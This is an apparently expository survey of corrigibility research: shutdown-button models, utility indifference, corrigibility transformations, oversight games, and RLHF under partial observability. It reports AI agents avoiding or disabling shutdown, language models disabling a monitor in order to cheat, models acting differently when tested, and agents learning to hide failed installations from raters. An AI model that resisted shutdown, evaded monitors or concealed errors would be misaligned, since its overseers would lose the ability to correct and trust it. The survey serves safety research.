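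*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of the problem. A robot chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to a human, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. The robot doesn't know θ but infers it from the human's orders, which it correctly treats as strong evidence.

There is also a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead.

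| | True value of the risky option | Value the faulty robot computes |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky option in both rows, so no order can change its choice. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and a loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever the human does, and about −1.05 with the best possible orders.

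Carey then adds a shutdown button. Once the robot has set out on the risky option, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The button doesn't change what the faulty robot does, because the robot treats the order as further evidence about θ and prefers to continue for either value of θ. In the off-switch theorem, a robot has a reason to wait for the human's answer because it might change the robot's plans, but no answer could change this robot's plans.

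The result improves if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down whenever it is told to. The human can now order the safe option every time, and order shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. A working robot yields 1 and a faulty robot yields 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The human gives the same orders for both values of θ, so this policy works even if the robot learns nothing about what the human wants.

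OpenAI made a sign error while training an early language model on human ratings. A code change reversed the reward, and a second reversal kept the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The engineers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

Other errors, including a wrong initial belief about θ, can have the same effect in Carey's framework. To rely on the off-switch theorem, designers would need a machine that is uncertain about everything that could matter. They would also have to keep serious errors out of the approximations any real system has to use.

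### Going round the button

Hard-coded obedience takes effect only in states where the shutdown button works. Carey gives the robot a third route, which leads to the risky outcome without passing through the state where the human can order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes this route because it values the risky outcome highly and would have to obey a shutdown order if it went through that state. A loss of 50 again occurs in 5 percent of cases, and the expected value is again negative.

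Trained agents do this too. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) trained small neural networks to cross a grid to a target. The path led over a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time, and a button elsewhere disabled the signal. When Hudson gave the agents no way to refuse a shutdown, they learned to disable the signal first in 62.5 percent of 64 training runs. In a variant with one fewer source of shutdown signals, they did so in 79.7 percent of runs.

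An older idea is to compensate the machine for being shut down. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would lose that reason if it were indifferent to the explosion.

The reward for shutting down has to be set correctly, as Soares and colleagues prove. Suppose an agent's task is worth 10 to it, and there is a 20 percent chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Deceiving them would reduce that chance to zero but lower the task's value to 9. If the agent receives c for shutting down, honesty is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2c and deception is worth 9, so it deceives them whenever c is below 5. If it could instead raise the chance of a press to 90 percent, with the same loss of task value, it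 would do so whenever c is above about 10.1. A reward of 10, equal to what it would get by continuing, removes both incentives.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. If an agent's preferences meet six conditions, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and try to cause a press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Most of the conditions are standard in decision theory. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button, and designers might try to build an agent that doesn't meet this condition.

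Carey finds two ways for the payment to fail. If it is very large, the robot shuts down whether or not it is faulty, and the human gets nothing. If it equals what the robot would expect to gain by continuing from the button state, the result depends on small effects of going around the button. If going around it is slightly worse for the robot, the robot accepts shutdown and the human can get 0.9 again. If going around it is slightly better, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the robot does so and the expected value is negative.

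Keeping the robot exactly indifferent at all times doesn't help either, because then its preferences don't determine what it does. If it lets the human break every tie, it defers constantly and loses its autonomy. An indifferent robot also has no reason to keep the button working.

Some researchers deliberately give the machine a large reward for shutting down. *Shutdown-seeking AI (2024)* proposes making shutdown the machine's own goal, so that a machine able to escape human control would switch itself off instead of causing harm. Soares and colleagues had already objected that a machine unable to reach its own shutdown button might do something terrible to make people press it. The guarantee then depends on a model of the overseers again, because designers have to predict what would provoke people into pressing the button. *The Law of Stop (2026)* points out that a similar scheme by Conitzer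 also assumes that developers will stop building stronger machines once one has shut itself down.

Carey concludes that designers need a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Ideally, they could verify its code rigorously. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the programmers got the system's goals or beliefs badly wrong. Carey thought such a system quite feasible but did not construct one. Three later designs try to supply these incentives in different ways.

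### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate utility functions, or heads, in order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for an answer, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
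3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. **Task:** ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The agent maximises the weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that fall from each head to the next. Obedience wins only if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2. The most the agent could give up in return is 2 on truthfulness, 1 on impact and 2B on the task, so the designers need

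2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

Two similar conditions keep the lower heads in order. In a single round, an agent with these weights always waits, even for a human who is irrational or badly informed. This avoids the cases that Garber and colleagues found, in which giving the human more information made the assistant ask less often.

Real heads would be learned and therefore imperfect, so Nayebi's theorem allows for two kinds of error. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference in any possible history between the total utility the agent has learned and the one its designers intended. The control error, ε_ctrl, is how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best available. The probability that the agent acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or takes a high-impact step is then at most

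(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions. If each margin is 10 and both errors are 0.01, the bound is 1.5 percent.

Designers can't improve the bound just by choosing larger weights, because multiplying every weight by ten makes both the margins and the effect of any head's error ten times larger. A harder problem is that ε_model is the worst-case error, while training usually controls the average error. A deference head that is accurate on millions of requests but badly wrong on one rare kind has a large ε_model.

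The multi-round version of the theorem is far weaker. It requires every margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ and γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to the current one. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, while S is always larger than 4α₄, so the requirement can hold only if γ is below 1/9, whereas an agent that plans ahead has a γ close to 1. Even with γ at 1/9, the bound on the probability of failure after ten rounds is more than 400 million times the bound after one. The theorem therefore offers no useful assurance about an agent that works through a long task.

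Nayebi also proves that an agent can be obedient without being beneficial, and vice versa. To show that people benefit, he adds two assumptions from earlier work by Carey and Tom Everitt. "Caution" means that shutting down does no harm on average. "Vigilance" means that the human switches the agent off whenever the available information suggests that the action would be worse than shutdown. Vigilance is hard for someone who has to approve every action, because attention fades, as it did among Anthropic's testers.

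In this design, the agent can wait for approval without any of the four parts of an overseer model. What the human wants matters only to the task head, which Nayebi suggests training with RLHF, so an error about it affects only the head with the lowest priority. But an assessor who wants to show that waiting protects anyone still needs to know what the human knows, how they respond and whether they are paying attention. The truthfulness head helps only a little with what the human knows, because an agent that tells the human nothing still gets the highest score on it.

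### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation starts with almost any goal and changes how the agent is rewarded for pursuing it. At every step, the agent can accept or refuse updates to its goals, including a shutdown, sent through an official channel. There is no penalty for refusing, so the agent has no reason to put effort into disabling the channel or deceiving the people who use it.

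The designers then reward each action by what it would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse. They add a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

reward = Q(action, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts

Here Q is the long-run value under the original goal. The agent maximises only the immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it has no incentive to keep its goal.

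Suppose reaching the target on Hudson's grid is worth 10 and a detour to disable the shutdown signal costs 1. An agent that goes straight there and accepts shutdown has a 10 percent chance of arriving. With δ = 1, the values are:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 1 | 11 |
| Disable the signal, then refuse | 9 | 9 |
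| Disable the signal, then accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses shutdown. If its designers forbid refusal, it disables the signal. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight and accepts shutdown. In Hudson's experiment, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 percent of runs, about as often as the signal appeared, while none of the other methods reached 10 percent.

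Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 percent of the time with the transformed one. They tried to cheat in about 90 percent of cases with either goal. The transformation made them accept correction, which is all it promises, but didn't improve what they were trying to do. Because the goal was only in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show whether training could instil it reliably.

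The method does not fix the problem in Carey's last example. Hudson notes that nothing strictly discourages an agent from blocking updates if blocking has no downside for the agent, so designers must give it at least a slight one. If the route around the button brings a small benefit of its own, the transformed agent takes that route, because the benefit counts under the original goal. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone requests an update.

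To accept an update, the agent needs to know only that the message came through the right channel. It doesn't rely on any part of a model of its overseers. The overseers still have to notice the problem, understand it and send the update in time, so a safety argument still depends on what they know, how they respond and what they pay attention to. Their wants matter to that argument only for judging whether the original goal was a good one.

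### Letting the agent learn when to ask

*The Oversight Game* leaves more to the overseer. A fixed, already trained AI proposes an action at each step. A control layer around it chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or check. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and the human checks. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The design deliberately gives the human no way to override the control layer when it acts without asking, because it is meant for situations in which forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible.

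Its main theorem covers games in which the agent's value is a shared quantity Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's behaviour, and the human's value is the same Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the human's behaviour hasn't changed, so Φ must have risen. The human then can't lose, provided that their own extra term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. The paper calls this condition the ask-burden assumption. It fails for people who benefit from being asked, for example by staying familiar with the work.

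The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players identical rewards, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and checking. The theorem is then trivial, because whatever is good for one player is equally good for the other. Designers can assign that reward to software, but they can't ensure that it describes a person.

In the larger of two experiments, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the roles of agent and human on 144 scenarios about using software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4 percent of the time and the model playing the human checked 99.8 percent of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 percent. These rates are impressive for separately trained models, but both models learned from the same reward. If a real person checked risky requests only as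 often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the same agent would get effective oversight at about 14 percent of risky steps.

The agent in this game needs no model of the human's beliefs, and it doesn't have to infer what the human wants, because a list of unsafe actions and a few penalties replace that inference. It still depends on the human's responses and attention, since asking someone who isn't checking changes nothing. The safety argument also assumes that the human knows enough to recognise danger, though not necessarily what to do instead. In a simpler grid experiment, the "human" picked a safe move at random, and the pair learned to avoid every hazard.

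Thorstad is more sceptical of this whole line of work, arguing that solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably and that the evidence for the problem is thinner than many researchers assume. The loss of usefulness varies a good deal between these designs. Nayebi's agent asks before doing anything, which would make it tiresome to use, while Hudson proves that the transformation does not reduce performance until someone sends an update.

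### Building systems that hardly model people

Some safety researchers would keep models of people out of the whole system as far as possible, not just out of the stop mechanism. One of their arguments is that human audits are more reliable when the AI knows little about people. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and human experts examine the plan. If the AI has a good model of the experts, it may find a plan that merely looks good to them, which may be easier than finding one that is good. If it knows about trains and traffic but little about people, a plan that looks good to the experts is more likely to be good.

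Avoiding human models would not make audits fully independent. Developers who reject bad plans and adjust the system until a plan passes are also selecting for plans that fool them. But they do this far less often than a system that searches for approval at every step.

Another argument is that a bug could make a system with a detailed model of human values aim at exactly what people most want to avoid, as happened on a small scale with OpenAI's reversed reward. A faulty system that pursues some abstract goal might harm people only as a side effect. The knowledge a system needs to predict people is also close to what it needs to manipulate them. And a system that accurately represents people's values gives its enemies something to threaten.

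There is also no sharp boundary between helpful and manipulative ways of dealing with people, so it is hard to permit one and forbid the other. The boundary between thinking about transistors and thinking about people might be much clearer, and overseers could perhaps watch for a system that crosses it. On this view, developers need a system that can do enough within that boundary to get the world through the dangerous period, even if it can't do everything safely.

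The main reply, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that such systems would not be very useful. People want very few of the things a powerful system could do, and picking those out takes a lot of information about people. A system with that information has a model of people, whether or not anyone intended it. Even the transport planner has to know where people want to go. Methods such as impact penalties seem to avoid human models only because they address safety and not usefulness.

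Shah also doubts that the strategy is feasible. If systems without human models are less capable, developers who build them will fall behind those who don't. The strategy could work if countries coordinated very closely, or if one developer had such a large lead that it could use a limited system to prevent others from building dangerous ones. But that system would have to help carry out a plan affecting the whole world without modeling how people would react to it.

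Shah accepts part of the argument. How much a system has to learn about people depends on its job. A system that designs transistors mostly has to learn about transistors, even if people rate its designs, while a system that sells things has to learn about customers. It therefore makes sense to use powerful AI for science and manufacturing before using it for marketing. Shah thinks losing independent audits would be a real loss, but a small one compared with the benefit of getting a system's goals right.

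### Systems trained on human text

Developers of general-purpose language models can no longer realistically avoid human models altogether. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, much of it about what people want, believe and do, and further training rewards them for answers that people like. Developers can still avoid human models in narrow systems that learn from simulations or automatic checks. In general systems, they can still keep human models out of a particular safeguard.

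An instruction to stop doesn't take the human model out of the guarantee if the language model has to interpret the instruction. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Even when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 avoided it in 2 percent of runs.

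Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, by continuing to request the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. That is reassuring about the models' motives, but if a system stops only when it correctly understands that its overseer wants it to stop, the guarantee still depends on a learned model of the overseer.

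Newer tests use more ordinary work. *ShutdownMod (2026)* inserts shutdown requests at different points in existing agent tasks, such as fixing software. It also cites evidence that models can behave differently when they detect a test. A model that stops promptly in tests may therefore still rely on the remaining part of its overseer model, its estimate of who is watching.

A safeguard outside the model avoids this. An operating system can end a process without relying on the model to interpret anything, and a permission system can withhold access to a bank account whatever the model believes about its user. *The Law of Stop* recommends such external layers wherever nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. These layers don't need the agent's cooperation, but they face the same difficulty as Carey's hard-coded button if the agent can copy itself to another machine or find another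 way to the account.

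## Correcting feedback for what the overseer could not see

A stop button outside the model protects people only if someone has a reason to press it, and no one does if the agent hides its failures. Training on human ratings can produce such an agent, because raters reward what they think happened. Some researchers therefore want the system's model of its overseers to be richer rather than smaller, so that it represents what overseers believe as well as what they want.

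The best argument for this view is that every method that learns from ratings already assumes something about the rater's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF leaves those beliefs out, which amounts to assuming that the rater knows everything that happened. Nobody knows that much about an agent that works through thousands of files and web pages. Collecting more ratings won't help if the new raters miss the same things.

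A correct model of what raters believe can turn even a mistaken rating into useful evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Some raters who watched it on video thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rated it well. Ordinary RLHF treats these ratings as approval of hovering in front of a ball. A learner with a correct model of the raters' beliefs would interpret the ratings as approval of grasping, which is what the raters meant.

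### What a rating is about

A history s is the full sequence of events, and G(s) is its value to the rater. Ordinary RLHF applies the Boltzmann formula to pairs of histories, so for a given β, the probability that a rater prefers s to s′ depends only on the difference G(s) − G(s′). Each difference corresponds to exactly one probability, so a learner can calculate the difference from how often raters prefer s. With enough comparisons, it can recover G up to a constant, which doesn't matter because it changes the value of every history by the same amount.

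Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop the assumption that the rater sees the history. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that history s lies behind it. The log is then worth an average over the histories the rater considers possible:

V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o)·G(s)

The rater still follows the Boltzmann formula but compares V(o) with V(o′). The learner, however, has the full histories and treats each choice as a verdict on them. If a history s always produces the same log, O(s), the learner therefore ends up with

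G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

Lang and colleagues' observation return function assigns each history the value that it appears to have to the overseer. If logs are partly random, the function averages this apparent value over the logs that the history could produce. An agent that maximises the function makes its work look as good as possible, even with unlimited data and perfect training. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

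Apparent and true value agree on average in one unrealistic case, where the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. Such a rater could give correct feedback without looking at anything, by calculating how well the agent does on average.

### Hiding an error message

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on a graphics chip. The rater reads the log, which always shows a successful CUDA installation, but the agent can hide a failed one by using an option that discards error messages. Installing the drivers is worth 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further penalty r, here 1, because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

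Suppose the CUDA installation fails. If the agent logs the error, the history is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater can see this from the log. If the agent hides the error, the history is worth −5, but the log contains only the confirmation for the drivers. The rater thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and a 50 percent chance that it never tried to install CUDA, worth 1. The rater therefore values the history at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

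The hidden failure now looks better to the rater than the logged one, although it is worse. With β = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure 88 percent of the time, but someone who knew what had happened would prefer it 27 percent of the time.

The next table averages over successful and failed installations, assuming each is equally likely. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

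| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50 percent suspicion, training selects the agent that hides errors. It selects the honest agent only if suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent here. Training also makes the rater's belief outdated. The trained agent always tries to install CUDA, so every log that doesn't mention CUDA now hides a failure, while the rater still thinks half of them are harmless.

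### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Making the rater more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The agent should then install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, because trying CUDA and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater with 90 percent suspicion assigns a value of −4.4 to the log of an agent that stopped, so training selects the logged attempt, which proves that the agent hid nothing. At every level of suspicion, hiding errors looks better to the rater than stopping, so ordinary RLHF can't find the right behaviour in this case.

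Lang and colleagues define both kinds of failure by comparing a policy (a way of behaving) with a reference policy. A history's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value. Each error is zero if there is no such excess.

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it looks better to the rater.
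- A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's and its true value is lower too.

With an even chance of success and 50 percent suspicion, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. The futile attempt to install CUDA is overjustification, because it lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 while reducing true value by 3.5. Neither definition requires intent on the agent's part. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

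Their theorem assumes that each history always produces the same observation. Suppose policy π* is optimal but doesn't look optimal to the rater, and policy π_obs looks optimal but isn't. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. Since π_obs has higher apparent value and lower true value than π*, this difference is larger for π_obs, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower. If its overestimation is higher, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, which also requires higher apparent value. If its underestimation is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, which also requires lower true value.

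The theorem doesn't limit how much true value is lost, and it describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. It also assumes Boltzmann-rational raters, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic, and they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

Both failures can occur together. In another example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a mathematics package. By default, the log reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The attempt is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success is worth 5 more than stopping after Python, and failure is worth 1 less. The agent can also switch on detailed logging, which confirms a successful installation but lowers the value of the outcome by 1 because the rater dislikes long logs.

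The best policy is to try quietly, which is worth 2 on average. If the rater is 90 percent confident that a silent log means success, stopping appears to be worth 4.5, so the agent stops and takes credit for work it hasn't done. If the rater is only 10 percent confident, the agent turns on detailed logging. The agent switches between these two behaviours at 30 percent confidence, and training doesn't select the quiet attempt at any level of confidence.

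### What a known belief model can recover

A learner that knows B can look for a return function whose averages under the rater's beliefs reproduce the rater's choices. There may be several. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, a candidate G̃ fits the choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that no rating can reveal. To qualify, G′ must average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation, and it must be possible to produce it by adding up rewards for the individual states in a history. The set of all such changes is the *ambiguity*. In linear algebra it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ turns rewards for states into returns for histories. If it contains only zero, the ratings determine G up to a constant, and the learner can find the best policy.

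The CUDA example remains ambiguous even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Suppose the rater thinks both equally likely. The true reward is 10 in either case, but rewards of 110 for discarding the messages and −90 for keeping them would have the same average and produce the same ratings. A learner that settled on those rewards would teach the agent to hide errors.

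The ambiguity does disappear in the NumPy example. The rater can't distinguish a quiet success from no attempt, but a history's value is the sum of the rewards for its states, so the learner can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs. It can then infer the value of a quiet success, provided that the rater considers one possible. Without using this reward structure, the learner couldn't distinguish the values of two histories that always produce the same log from the ratings and the belief model alone.

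A designer will know a real person's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues show that this need not be fatal if the ambiguity vanishes. If the assumed belief model is wrong by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most

ρ·‖G‖·Q

where ‖G‖ measures the size of the true returns and Q depends on the rater's true beliefs. Q is large when very different return functions would produce almost the same ratings, and a small error in the belief model can then do a lot of damage.

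In the NumPy example, suppose the rater is 10 percent confident that a silent log means success. The log is then worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 more than one known to mean that the agent stopped. A learner that knows the 10 percent divides by it and recovers the correct value of 5. A learner that assumes 20 percent infers 2.5 and wrongly switches to detailed logging, as does any learner that assumes more than 12.5 percent. If the rater is 90 percent confident, the silent log is worth 4.5 more, and no overestimate of the rater's confidence makes the learner switch.

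Lang and colleagues tested these ideas on both examples with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. They fitted a reward model to the rater's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of histories, then computed the optimal policy for that model. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings. The version that used the correct belief model found the best policy in three of them. It failed in the CUDA example at 50 percent suspicion, where the ambiguity remains. The ambiguity also remains at 90 percent suspicion, so Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

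Their theory therefore explains two of the three successes. Each result was the same across ten training runs. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they involved no people, and nobody had to find out what the rater believed.

Modelling the rater's beliefs does not always improve on ordinary RLHF, which ignores them. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. They suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously when several return functions fit.

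The learner may also have to estimate hidden facts. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learners that estimate the hidden state of the world from incomplete records and use those estimates to interpret preferences. Its bound covers every step from incomplete records to inferred rewards. Whether the estimates help depends on their accuracy and on the available preference data.

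### Features instead of full histories

Lang and Forré assume that people think about a log in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability, rather than forming a probability for every possible sequence of events. The rater attaches a weight to each feature. The rating is the weighted sum of the feature strengths the rater believes are present, given the observation, and the true value uses the same weights with the history's true feature strengths. The learner works out the weights from the ratings and the believed strengths, then applies them to the true strengths.

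One of their examples uses four features of code. Suppose the rater weights vulnerability at −5, syntax error at −2, simplicity at 1 and validity at 3. If a block of code is valid but contains a vulnerability that the rater misses, the rater gives it a 3 when its true value is −2. If the rater never spots a vulnerability in any block, the ratings contain no information about the weight on vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalizes them.

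Suppose the rater does spot the vulnerability in another block, which has the same true features but gets a rating of −2. If the learner has access to the rater's beliefs about each block, it can infer a weight of 3 for validity and −5 for vulnerability, and correct the mistaken rating to −2. The rater must catch some vulnerabilities for this to work, but not all of them.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the true value of every history. This holds whenever the true features of every possible history are a weighted combination of features the rater believes to be present in some of the observations. In practice, raters must at least sometimes recognise each kind of problem that can occur. Prior knowledge about how the rater values features can make up for missing observations. Lang and Forré infer a child's taste in stories from ratings of four stories,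 and need only three if they already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

Designers don't know which features a real person uses either. Lang and Forré therefore define a *covering* model as one that, for any weights the person might have, can produce the same ratings and true values as the true belief model, perhaps with quite different features. If a covering model is also complete, any weights that reproduce the ratings also give the true values, so the learner doesn't need to know the person's own features.

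A more flexible model covers more possible people but is harder to make complete, because its ambiguity is at least as large as that of any model it covers. In Lang and Forré's example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid, and the rater, who sees it from one side, wants it to press a button. A model that allows a separate reward for each orientation of the scene covers this rater but is not complete. Adding the assumption that orientation doesn't matter makes the model complete, and it still covers this rater. But it no longer covers someone who cares about orientation, so the designers have to know something about the rater in advance.

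### Building a belief model from a language model

Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. One copy of the model processes the full record of what the agent did, and its activity supplies the true features. A second "rater copy" processes only what the rater saw, and its activity supplies the believed features. The learner fits weights that reproduce the ratings from the rater copy's activity, then applies the same weights to the first copy's activity. The idea relies on evidence that a weighted sum of a model's internal activity can often pick out concepts that people use.

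The rater copy has to share the rater's blind spots, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further for that purpose, or using an earlier and less capable version. They acknowledge that a model might imitate a person in its output but not in its internal activity. In the code example, the rater copy might output that the block is safe while its internal activity still represents the vulnerability. The learner could then take the good rating as evidence that the rater likes vulnerabilities, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

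Lang and Forré haven't tested the proposal, so an assessor would need a way to check a belief model built like this. How well the model reproduces the ratings is a poor test, because a rating of 3 for the faulty block could come from a rater who missed the vulnerability or from one who noticed it and didn't mind. An assessor often can't distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make using their choices alone.

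Checking the beliefs directly would be better. An assessor could plant known vulnerabilities in code, ask raters what they think each block contains, and compare their answers with the beliefs the model assigns to them. The assessor could also show raters what they missed and ask them to rate the code again. A good belief model should predict the new ratings from the old ones.

Both checks compare the model with real people, but they require someone who knows the truth and can explain it to the raters. Lang and Forré mainly want to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. If no person can tell whether a complicated program is safe, a second rating is no better than the first, and the assessor has to trust the AI model that supplies the true features. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the AI about what it knows, but this requires a reliable way to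 elicit latent knowledge.

The theory also has gaps that matter in practice. Lang and Forré have no result for a model that almost covers the true one, so the robustness theorem for belief models over histories doesn't carry over. They assume raters give numerical scores, but RLHF usually collects comparisons, which determine the scores only up to a constant. If the total strength of the features varies between observations, that constant can distort the inferred values.

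The simplest version of the proposal is much easier to check. If the raters' only problem is that they lack information they would understand, designers can train the reward model on exactly what the raters saw and give it the full record only after training. An engineer can verify this by comparing the raters' screens with the reward model's input. This stops the reward model from learning to reward things the raters couldn't see, but whether it judges full records correctly would have to be tested experimentally.

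### Raters who differ

Raters also have beliefs about what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If training then produces an imperfect driver, that preference can send the car over the edge. A rater who underestimates the car makes it waste time on the long road.

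In their human study, telling raters different things about an agent's abilities significantly changed the raters' preferences. A model of raters' beliefs that covers only what happened would miss this effect. The finding also suggests that telling raters accurately what the agent can do would be a simpler remedy than modelling the error.

Raters also vary in reliability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, review methods that give each rater a separate β. They point out that a single β per rater is often too coarse, because a rater can be reliable on one kind of question but not another.

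Suppose a security engineer has β = 3 on code and β = 0.5 on prose, while an editor has the reverse. They disagree about which of two programs is better, and the learner starts out giving each program a 50 percent chance of being better by a margin of 1. If it uses the right values of β, it becomes 92 percent confident in the engineer's choice. If it uses one overall β for each rater, the two values are equal and it stays at 50 percent. Newer methods let β depend on the subject or on the rater's background. Liu and colleagues also describe a method that jointly chooses which conversations to have rated and who rates them, so that the engineer gets the questions about code.

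A better estimate of β can't replace a belief model, because β describes how often people choose at random, not what they systematically miss. In the CUDA example, the rater prefers the hidden failure 88 percent of the time, although it is worth less than the logged one. Lowering β can raise the predicted rate to nearly 50 percent, but no positive β can raise it above that. A learner without a belief model would infer that this rater reliably prefers hidden failures.

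Combining several raters' judgments doesn't necessarily help either. If each of eleven raters independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting a vulnerability, a majority will spot it only about 8 percent of the time. Majority voting improves accuracy only when individual raters are right more often than wrong.

How to combine and check ratings also depends on why designers ask for them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, and raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. If raters stand in for the designers, the designers can check the ratings against their own answers. If raters provide evidence about security, they should be experts, and agreement among them is a good sign. If they represent the public, they should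 be a representative sample, and disagreement among them doesn't indicate error. Coyne recommends using different procedures for different aspects of an output.

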